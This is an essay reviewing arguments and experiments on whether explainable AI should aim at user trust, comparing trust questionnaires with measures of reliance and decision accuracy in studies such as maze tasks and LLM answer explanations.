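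They would instead have everyone in an experiment do the same task with an AI system, and give explanations only to a randomly chosen group. It also helps to measure how well people and the system do separately. Suppose doctors alone diagnose about 80 patients in 100 correctly, the system alone about 90, doctors with the system about 86, and doctors with the system and its explanations about 89. Unlike a trust questionnaire, these measurements would show that the explanations are useful, since they prevent about three wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and that, on accuracy alone, the hospital would do better still to use the system without the doctors.

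Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people used an AI system to help identify trees from a picture of a single leaf. People did about as well as the system alone when they saw no explanations, and better when they saw them. Davis and colleagues see the result without explanations as a sign of overtrust. That seems too harsh, because people who can't identify leaves have no better option than to follow the system. But the improvement is good evidence that the explanations helped.

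They also say that finding no significant difference between the groups falsifies the hypothesis that an explanation is useful. This is reasonable only for large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 independent decisions in each group.

The main objection to this approach is that participants in a laboratory use the system because the experimenter tells them to, whereas doctors in a hospital may ignore it. Suppose one kind of explanation raises doctors' accuracy from 80% to 88%, but is so tedious that only a quarter of them keep using the system. A simpler kind raises accuracy only to 85%, but four fifths of the doctors keep using the system. A single laboratory session would favour the tedious explanations, but across all the doctors they prevent only 0.25 × 8 = 2 mistakes per 100 patients, while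 the simpler ones prevent 0.8 × 5 = 4.

Davis and colleagues partly accept this. They would allow researchers to measure trust in long-term studies of a whole system in real use. Even in those studies, researchers can count how often doctors open a system to see whether they keep using it. Trust ratings would be useful mainly for explaining why some doctors stopped.

Davis and colleagues are also closer to the supporters of appropriate trust than they seem. In one of their proposed tasks, people accept or reject the system's answers, and researchers score the accuracy of the final decisions. Davis and colleagues describe this task as calibrating users' appropriate trust. A supporter of appropriate trust could run the same experiment and would only name the result differently.

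### Building systems that deserve trust

Kästner and colleagues would engineer systems to be trustworthy before trying to make people trust them. Their practical reason is that developers can make a system more accurate or less biased, but have little control over what users have heard about similar products. Their moral reason is that an untrustworthy system can do great harm if people trust it, while a trustworthy one usually has better consequences even if people don't. They also expect trust in a trustworthy system to last longer, because the system will seldom disappoint its users.

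They use an unusual definition of trustworthiness, in which a system is trustworthy for a particular person in a particular context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. So a new cancer detector can be trustworthy for the engineer who built it but not for his friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it. Explanations may not make the oncologist trust the detector, but they can give her good grounds for trusting it if she does.

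The obvious reply is that a trustworthy system goes unused if nobody trusts it. The moral argument works best when people have no choice about using the system. If a court obliges its judges to use a risk assessment, defendants are better off with a fair one, whatever the judges think of it. But a diagnostic system that doctors are free to ignore helps nobody if they all ignore it. Kästner and colleagues want both trust and trustworthiness, and recommend research on how to increase trust in systems that deserve it. They claim only that trustworthiness should take priority, which seems right, since it is not worth persuading doctors to use a system until it works.

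It is less clear that people need explanations to be justified in believing that a system works. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews several such arguments. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can be justified in trusting a medical algorithm because it is reliable, even if nobody can see how it works. Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. On this view, the oncologist would need only good test results to be justified in believing that the system works.

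Buijsman replies that a doctor who prescribes aspirin can still explain her decision, for instance by citing trials in which the drug worked. A diagnostic system takes over part of the decision, so it should be compared with the doctor rather than the drug.

His point about individual cases seems stronger. A system that is right 95% of the time may do much worse on unusual patients. Software can flag these patients as outliers, but the flag doesn't show which of them the system handled sensibly. An explanation might, if the doctor knows enough to judge it. Buijsman suspects that only experiments can show whether explanations help people spot the system's mistakes in such cases.

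Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that hospitals can both test a system and explain it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation may reveal that a model makes no medical sense before anyone pays for a trial. That is a good reason for developers to use explanations, but not necessarily a reason to show them to every doctor.

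### Whether explanations work against trust

Suppose a doctor can either follow a system's diagnosis at once or spend a few minutes studying the explanation. If she trusts the system, she may see no need to study it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, build on this idea by treating trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. In the ideal case, a doctor monitors a system less because she is justified in believing that it is reliable, and its actual reliability is what led her to believe this. They describe four kinds of physician:

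| | Monitors the system little | Monitors it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds for believing it trustworthy | A trained physician who has learned its error patterns | A careful physician who finds it useful but watches for obvious errors |
| No good grounds | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used it |

On this account, explanations increase a doctor's trust only if they give her a good reason to check less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that they do, because tests can establish how reliable a system is without any explanations, and reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is itself a form of checking. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He asks for an explanation,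 sees that it highlights parts of the image far from the lesion, and decides to follow his own judgement. The explanation was useful because it let him check the output further.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (Narayanan and Tan, 2023) describes the conflict as one between two attitudes. Trusting a system means setting aside questions about its reliability, but people have to keep asking those questions to make good use of its explanations. A doctor who trusts a system may therefore stop examining the explanations meant to help her catch its mistakes.

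Both papers suggest dividing the two attitudes between different people. A patient may trust the combination of doctor and system because the doctor doesn't fully trust the system. Ferrario and Loi think explanations can increase this kind of public trust, since a doctor who understands the system better may be more likely to doubt it at the right moments.

The conflict depends on the premise that trust excludes monitoring, but the definitions most researchers use don't include that premise. Mayer and colleagues' definition applies whether or not the trusting party can monitor the other, and Lee and See's doesn't mention monitoring. A doctor may trust a colleague's judgement and still ask for a second opinion before major surgery, because a mistake would seriously harm the patient.

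Monitoring, like reliance, depends on more than trust. Ferrario and Loi allow for a physician who monitors a system very little and yet does not trust it in their sense, because she would like to check it but isn't free to. The same reasoning should apply in reverse to a physician who trusts the system but checks it because a hospital rule requires her to.

The premise is still partly true, since a doctor who independently checks every diagnosis gains little by trusting the system. But explanations may reduce how much she has to check. Suppose a full check takes five minutes and reading an explanation takes 30 seconds. Fully checking 100 diagnoses would take 500 minutes. If she reads all 100 explanations and fully checks only the 20 diagnoses whose explanations look odd, she spends 50 minutes reading and 100 minutes checking, or 150 minutes in total. She has good reason to do this if most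 of the system's errors are among those 20.

Explanations could also reduce checking later. Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that monitoring can build trust if things go well. They reply that monitoring can't raise trust in interactions that are already over. In their view, explanations can increase future trust only if developers have used them to make the system more reliable and tests have confirmed the improvement.

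This reply overlooks what users can learn. The trained physician in their own example monitors the system little because he has studied its errors and discussed its internal logic with the engineers. Those discussions sound much like explanations, and they helped justify his trust without changing the system.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Philosophers such as Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley hold that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because software lacks the goodwill or sense of obligation that trust requires. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call such requirements the "extra factor" that separates trust from reliance. For example, we feel betrayed when a friend reveals our secret, but only disappointed when the car doesn't start.

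*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the history of this objection. Its title quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" even though he belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for it.

Freiman also worries that people who call AI trustworthy will treat the software as responsible for harm, which would let its makers escape blame. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that companies can keep records of who did what, so people can hold the companies to account instead of trusting the AI. On her view, a useful explanation would presumably help trace a bad decision to the people who caused it, and the user's attitude to the software would hardly matter.

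Defenders of the term reply that people ordinarily trust many things that aren't human. Braun, Bleher and Hummel, whose argument Freiman reports, mention prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. The prosthesis is the best example, because a dog may well have motives and an institution consists of people. Lee and See's definition of trust, which engineers often use, doesn't require the trusted thing to have motives. Neither does the rational choice account in philosophy, on which trusting someone means judging that they will probably do as expected.

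Ryan and others object that the rational choice account describes mere reliance, because it can't explain why people feel betrayed. But Narayanan and Tan note that people can feel betrayed by a machine if they believe, even wrongly, that it chose to fail. They also cite Jonathan Tallant's paper "You can trust that ladder, but you shouldn't", which separates whether people do trust objects from whether they ought to.

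The outcome of this debate makes little difference to research on explanations or to measurement. An explanation can improve or worsen a doctor's attitude to a system, whatever researchers call that attitude. The objection matters more for questionnaires that ask whether a system is sincere or has integrity, because participants in Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' study interpreted such questions in conflicting ways.

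### What explanations could be for

The critics have proposed several other goals. Davis and colleagues suggest that explanations could help developers find faults or choose between models, help users understand a system or work with it, and help people challenge decisions about themselves. Buijsman adds accountability and control.

Cinà and colleagues emphasise oversight, because a medical system can fail in unforeseen ways even after passing a trial. They think explanations suit some data better than others. If a risk score depends on a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. A highlighted area of a scan is harder to interpret, because the system may not have identified a kidney even if the doctor sees one there.

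A goal such as understanding may be no clearer than trust. Benk and colleagues complain that researchers use so many terms for trust and related ideas that their results can't be compared. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, make a similar complaint about the qualities that explanations are supposed to give a system, such as interpretability, explainability and transparency. They say researchers rarely define these qualities precisely, yet assume that having them leads to a goal such as trust.

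Renftle and colleagues argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. People may find an explanation unconvincing, or they may trust a model without one because of its past performance or its maker's reputation. Because they leave open which goals explainable AI should have, Renftle and colleagues do not directly criticize the alternatives to trust as vague. But "understanding" is also a vague goal until someone specifies what the user should understand.

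Renftle and colleagues' remedy is to start from users' questions. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has classified an email as spam. She might ask why it did so, how the filter generally distinguishes spam from other email, or what spam really is. They argue that current methods can help only with questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes she can interpret. For instance, an explanation might show that the filter reacts to the sender's domain. To be useful, the simple function has to approximate the model closely, and Alice has to understand its inputs.

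This goal is modest, but researchers can partly test it. If the simple function gives the same answers as the filter for 97 out of 100 emails, it is a good approximation for emails of that kind. Researchers would still have to check whether Alice can interpret the function.

*Explainability Is Not a Feature* (2026) makes users central in a different way, by arguing that explainability depends on people's roles, the decision they face and the risks involved, and isn't a technical property of a model. It recommends selective explanations with a definite purpose. If this is right, no single score can rank methods of explanation for everyone, because a developer looking for a fault and a patient whose insurer has refused to cover treatment need to know different things. The paper still treats trust as a concern, warning that exhaustive explanations can undermine it. Whether that loss of trust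 is a drawback depends on whether the system deserves trust.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* goes further and proposes that we stop trying to explain opaque models to their users after the fact. It argues that explanations faithful to a complex model are too complicated for most users, while those simple enough to understand omit or misrepresent what the model does. It proposes that experts test and certify systems instead, and compares this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully knowing how it works. Researchers would still study the inside of models, and designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users.

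The dilemma seems overstated, because a simple explanation can leave out almost everything about a model and still be accurate on one point. Buijsman gives the example of counterfactual explanations, which identify a minimal change to the input that would alter the output. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £2,000 higher. This tells her very little about the model, but it can be true and useful. Certification is also limited, because it shows how often a system is right but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

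### Which goals are easier to measure

Researchers can know the right answer in advance for several of these goals, which they can't do for an attitude. The tests in the table are mostly adapted from ones Davis and colleagues propose.

| Goal | Possible test | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers explain why a model made certain mistakes, and researchers compare their answers with known causes | The chosen mistakes may be easier to explain than those in real use |
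| Understanding | People predict a system's output for new cases | People may predict well without understanding the system |
| Contesting decisions | People say what would change a decision, and researchers run the system again with that change | The change may be impossible, or the decision may be unfair |
| Oversight | People accept or reject outputs whose correctness researchers know | Errors may be much rarer in real use |
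| Trustworthiness | Researchers test a system's accuracy and fairness | These tests may leave out part of what working properly means |

Debugging is probably the easiest to measure. Some image classifiers have recognised wolves by the snow in the background or boats by the water around them. Researchers can give developers such a model, some with explanations and some without, and count how many in each group discover the problem.

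Understanding is harder to measure because a person's mental model of a system, like trust, can't be observed. Predictions of the system's outputs are only indirect evidence of understanding. If a system finds clots in 10% of scans, someone who always predicts "no clot" will be right 90% of the time. Testing people on equal numbers of both outputs removes this shortcut, but a doctor could still predict that the system will agree with her own diagnosis. If she and the system are both usually right, she will score well without knowing anything about how it works.

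In a test of contesting decisions, the system shows whether a proposed change would change the decision, but not whether the proposal is reasonable. Someone refused a loan might correctly discover that she would have got it if she were a man. She has passed the test, but she still needs a person at the bank to overturn the decision. Researchers would have to follow real appeals to find out whether explanations help people get decisions overturned.

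Kästner and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure trustworthiness reliably. Their definition requires that a system "works properly", a phrase they deliberately leave vague. Accuracy is fairly easy to test, but a hiring system, for instance, would also have to be fair, even if nobody had listed fairness as a requirement. The definition also requires that a particular person would be justified in believing the system works, and testing the system alone cannot establish that.

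Oversight is easy to score but hard to study realistically. If a system is wrong about one patient in 100, a doctor has to see about 1,000 patients to come across ten errors. Experimenters can save time by including more errors, but doctors who have just seen the system fail several times will probably watch it more closely than they would in a hospital. An explanation that helps them catch errors in the experiment may help less after 200 correct diagnoses in a row.

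## What experiments show about explanations, trust and reliance

Whether explainable AI should aim at trust depends partly on how explanations affect people's trust ratings and their decisions. Researchers measure the ratings mostly with questionnaires and study the decisions in experiments where they know which AI outputs are wrong.

### Do explanations raise trust ratings?

Explainability and trust seem to be positively correlated on average, but only weakly. For *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both, and kept 90 of the 1,305 they found. They report a pooled correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring this gives 0.038, so explainability and trust share about 4% of their variance.

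If all 90 studies had been experiments that gave explanations to half of the participants, this correlation would correspond to an effect size of

d = 2 × 0.196 / √(1 − 0.196²) = 0.40

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, explanations would raise average trust by about 0.56 points. By comparison, McGrath and colleagues' stories about good and bad systems had effects of at least 1.5.

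Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in correlations between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I²), and that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.37, so explanations may have almost no connection with trust in one setting and a moderate one in another. The narrower interval from 0.174 to 0.218 describes only the average correlation.

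That range also leaves little room for settings where explanations lower trust. Yet Baltes and colleagues, drawing on other reviews, write that explanations do not consistently increase trust and in many cases decrease it. Some of the disagreement may come from how Atf and Lewis selected papers. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the word "trust", and researchers may be less likely to use the word there when they find no effect on trust.

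Atf and Lewis used a funnel plot to check for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often. A funnel plot charts each study's result against its precision, and it has a gap on one side if small studies with disappointing results are missing. Their plot looked symmetrical, so they concluded that there was little bias. This is weak evidence, because they report no statistical test of the symmetry and large differences between studies make funnel plots hard to read.

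They also give two versions of the main result, both weak correlations. Their table gives 0.196 with a Z-value of 17.13, while their discussion gives 0.194 with a Z-value of 7.68 and an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. A Z-value of 7.68 would imply a wider interval, from about 0.15 to 0.24, so the figures in the table are probably right.

A bigger problem is that Atf and Lewis averaged studies with different methods and topics. Researchers measured trust with surveys and questionnaires in 60 of the studies. Atf and Lewis describe the other 30 as qualitative, using methods such as interviews and observation, although their rules excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics. Some interview studies report numbers, but it is unclear how 30 qualitative studies produced correlations comparable with those from questionnaires. The topics also varied widely, from data governance (17 studies)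 to user interface design (18).

Studies may also differ in what they mean by "explainability". An experimenter can give explanations to randomly chosen people and measure whether their trust rises. A survey can only show that people who find a system understandable also say they trust it, and they might give both answers because they generally like the system. The pooled figure does not separate these two kinds of evidence.

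The meta-analysis is therefore reasonable evidence of a small positive link between explanations and trust ratings, but it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Do explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, and noticed that the AI system would have done better without the people. In one experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy, even if they have stopped thinking about its answers.

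Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument about the logic question.

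People and the system together performed better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the system's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. If trust ratings had risen along with people's acceptance of the system's answers, a researcher using only a questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations worked.

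Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually justify their answers without being asked. These justifications are fluent but may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested their effect on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw a prepared response from an invented model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response could include a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

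| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with right answers and with wrong ones. Without sources, the increase for wrong answers was only 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance. But averaged over responses with and without sources, agreement with wrong answers rose from about 73% to 80%, which is unlikely to be chance. Overall accuracy still improved slightly, because agreement with right answers rose by more. (People did worse than a coin toss without help because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

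Kim and colleagues asked people whether Theta justified its answer well, but did not ask about trust. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. If trust ratings had followed the same pattern, a questionnaire alone would have shown a large benefit, but not that people were accepting more wrong answers.

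Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on problems that people could rarely solve themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one a model's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers, and another saw a summary of the trace.

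| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Someone who accepts every answer, or who guesses, has a difference of about zero, so a larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

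In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers, so they helped people as much as two-sided arguments, which argue both for and against an answer. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

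However, each percentage comes from only about 100 decisions. Even the increase in the difference from 6 to 21 points could be due to chance, so the experiment can't rank the explanations or firmly establish that any of them helps.

People's ratings of the explanations would have been a poor guide to which one to use. They most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time), although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said this least often about the reasoning trace (56.5%). People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%). Because people rated helpfulness rather than trust, these results suggest but don't prove that a trust questionnaire would mislead.

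Some experimenters have compared trust ratings with people's ability to find errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. They had planted an error in some of the reasoning. Participants said whether they saw an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and then whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

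| Planted error | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

In this case, a questionnaire would have led to roughly the right conclusion, because trust fell most for the errors that people noticed most. Park and colleagues stress that people trusted the system more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82) and describe trust as decoupled from scrutiny. That description seems too strong, since people who reported an error also tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.45).

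A questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect of tone. Park and colleagues varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "definitely" in the confident version. Compared with a neutral tone, the confident one cut the odds that people would report an error by about 39%, while trust ratings stayed the same. Some of the drop may be a reluctance to report errors of any kind, including ones that weren't there, but that would still mean people had become less critical.

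Everyone in this experiment had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users aren't asked this, so they would probably notice fewer errors.

### When do explanations help?

One theory is that people check an answer when checking is worth the effort. On this theory, overreliance is more a way to save work than a fixed human weakness, and an explanation reduces it only by making checking much easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to choose which of four exits a path led to, and a simulated AI system suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

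In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on large mazes but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. On a large maze, checking the coloured line for walls is far easier than searching for the exit.

The form of the explanation also affected reliance. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong suggestions as much as they did with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people tried this version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

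In the last study, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So people seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by not telling participants how accurate the system was or whether their answers were right. If this worked, trust ratings would have been similar with and without explanations, and a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit of the explanations.

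These are some of the clearest results in favour of explanations, but the mazes suited explanations unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a mistake anyone could see, a line through a wall. A highlighted patch on a lung scan may look much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were closer to the lung scan, since most of those for wrong answers were consistent and sounded sensible.

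In 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, Theta contradicted itself. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so those questions may have been easier. But the result agrees with that of Park and colleagues, whose participants noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps.

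Ratings of the explanations also fell, from 5.59 to 5.13 out of 7, so a questionnaire might have given some sign of the problem. But it would probably have understated it, because 5.13 is still a favourable rating for an explanation that contradicts itself.

Sources did better than explanations at reducing agreement with wrong answers. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When people opened a source, they gave the right answer to 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more. Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still ended up with that answer.

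The sources were real and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes provide links that aren't. Fake sources might raise trust without giving people anything to check. Sources also raised ratings of how well Theta justified its answer, from 2.58 to 4.45 when it was right and from 2.81 to 3.90 when it was wrong. A researcher who looked only at these ratings would have preferred explanations to sources for wrong answers, even though explanations increased agreement with wrong answers and sources reduced it.

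More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily help people who have little time to use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a language model's answer into claims, matches each one with evidence from scientific papers, and shows which claims have no support. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two texts that a language model had written about Mars missions, using the new tool for one and ordinary source quotations for the other.

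The researchers trusted the model less when they used the new tool. Their average rating on Hoffman and colleagues' scale, without the item about wariness, fell from 4.22 to 3.68. But they didn't edit the texts more. On a measure where 1 means keeping every word, they scored 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 with ordinary quotations. They also found the tool harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it within the roughly 20 minutes allowed for each task left them less time to edit.

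This is the clearest case of a questionnaire misleading when used alone, since the lower ratings would have suggested that people were taking more care. However, the measure of reliance is crude, because it counts keeping a correct sentence, which is good judgement, the same as keeping a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that trust can fall without people editing more, but not whether the tool made the texts more accurate.

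Showing people a case against the answer may also reduce overreliance. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that favoured the system's answer and, for some people, also the words that favoured the opposite answer. Highlighting both raised acceptance of wrong answers less than highlighting only the supporting words, but it did not improve overall accuracy. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, though the difference from seeing no explanation could be due to chance.

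Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the system. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that used several ways of doing this, such as making people wait before seeing an explanation. These methods reduced reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones. People performed best with the versions they trusted and liked least, so choosing the design with the highest trust ratings would have led to worse performance.

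### What the results mean for each goal

Explanations can help if the goal is acceptance, and the benefit depends on how accurate the system is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without sources would have raised people's accuracy from 0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8 = 62.7% to 0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 = 72.1%, because agreeing with a system that is mostly right usually improves accuracy. But people who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, so someone who wants only acceptance could gain more by publishing the system's accuracy, if people acted on it.

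The best design also depends on the system's accuracy, so designers shouldn't simply copy the option that did best in an experiment. When Theta was right half the time, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. On the same assumption about behaviour, adding the explanation would help once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time.

Successful explanations gave people a way to see that a particular answer was wrong, which is encouraging for supporters of appropriate trust. But better calibration may not be enough to improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which showing the system's confidence improved the calibration of trust but not the accuracy of decisions.

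The results give more support to Davis and colleagues' proposal to judge explanations by how well people do a task. Measuring people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI outputs revealed effects that did not appear in the ratings. These measurements also show that an explanation's usefulness depends on the task, since highlighting a path was useful on a large maze but made no clear difference on a small one.

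Missing steps are the most worrying error in explanations meant to support oversight. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed them only 39% of the time, and the researchers found that they were also the most common error in the reasoning of six real models. When an explanation leaves out an inconvenient fact, readers see nothing to object to. Sources could help, because a reader who opens one may find the missing fact.

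*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* calls for expert verification in place of explanations. The experiments partly support this, since checking helped more than reassurance did. But people in the maze studies could do the checking themselves once it was easy enough, so we don't have to choose between explanation and verification.

Kästner and colleagues' advice to make systems trustworthy first also looks sensible given the results of Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, a relative drop of about 13%. Developers could prevent as many accepted mistakes by removing about 13% of the system's errors, without users having to click on sources.

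None of these experiments tests whether explanations help developers find faults or help people challenge decisions about themselves. A reasoning trace that barely helps a student judge one answer might still show an engineer why a model keeps making the same mistake.
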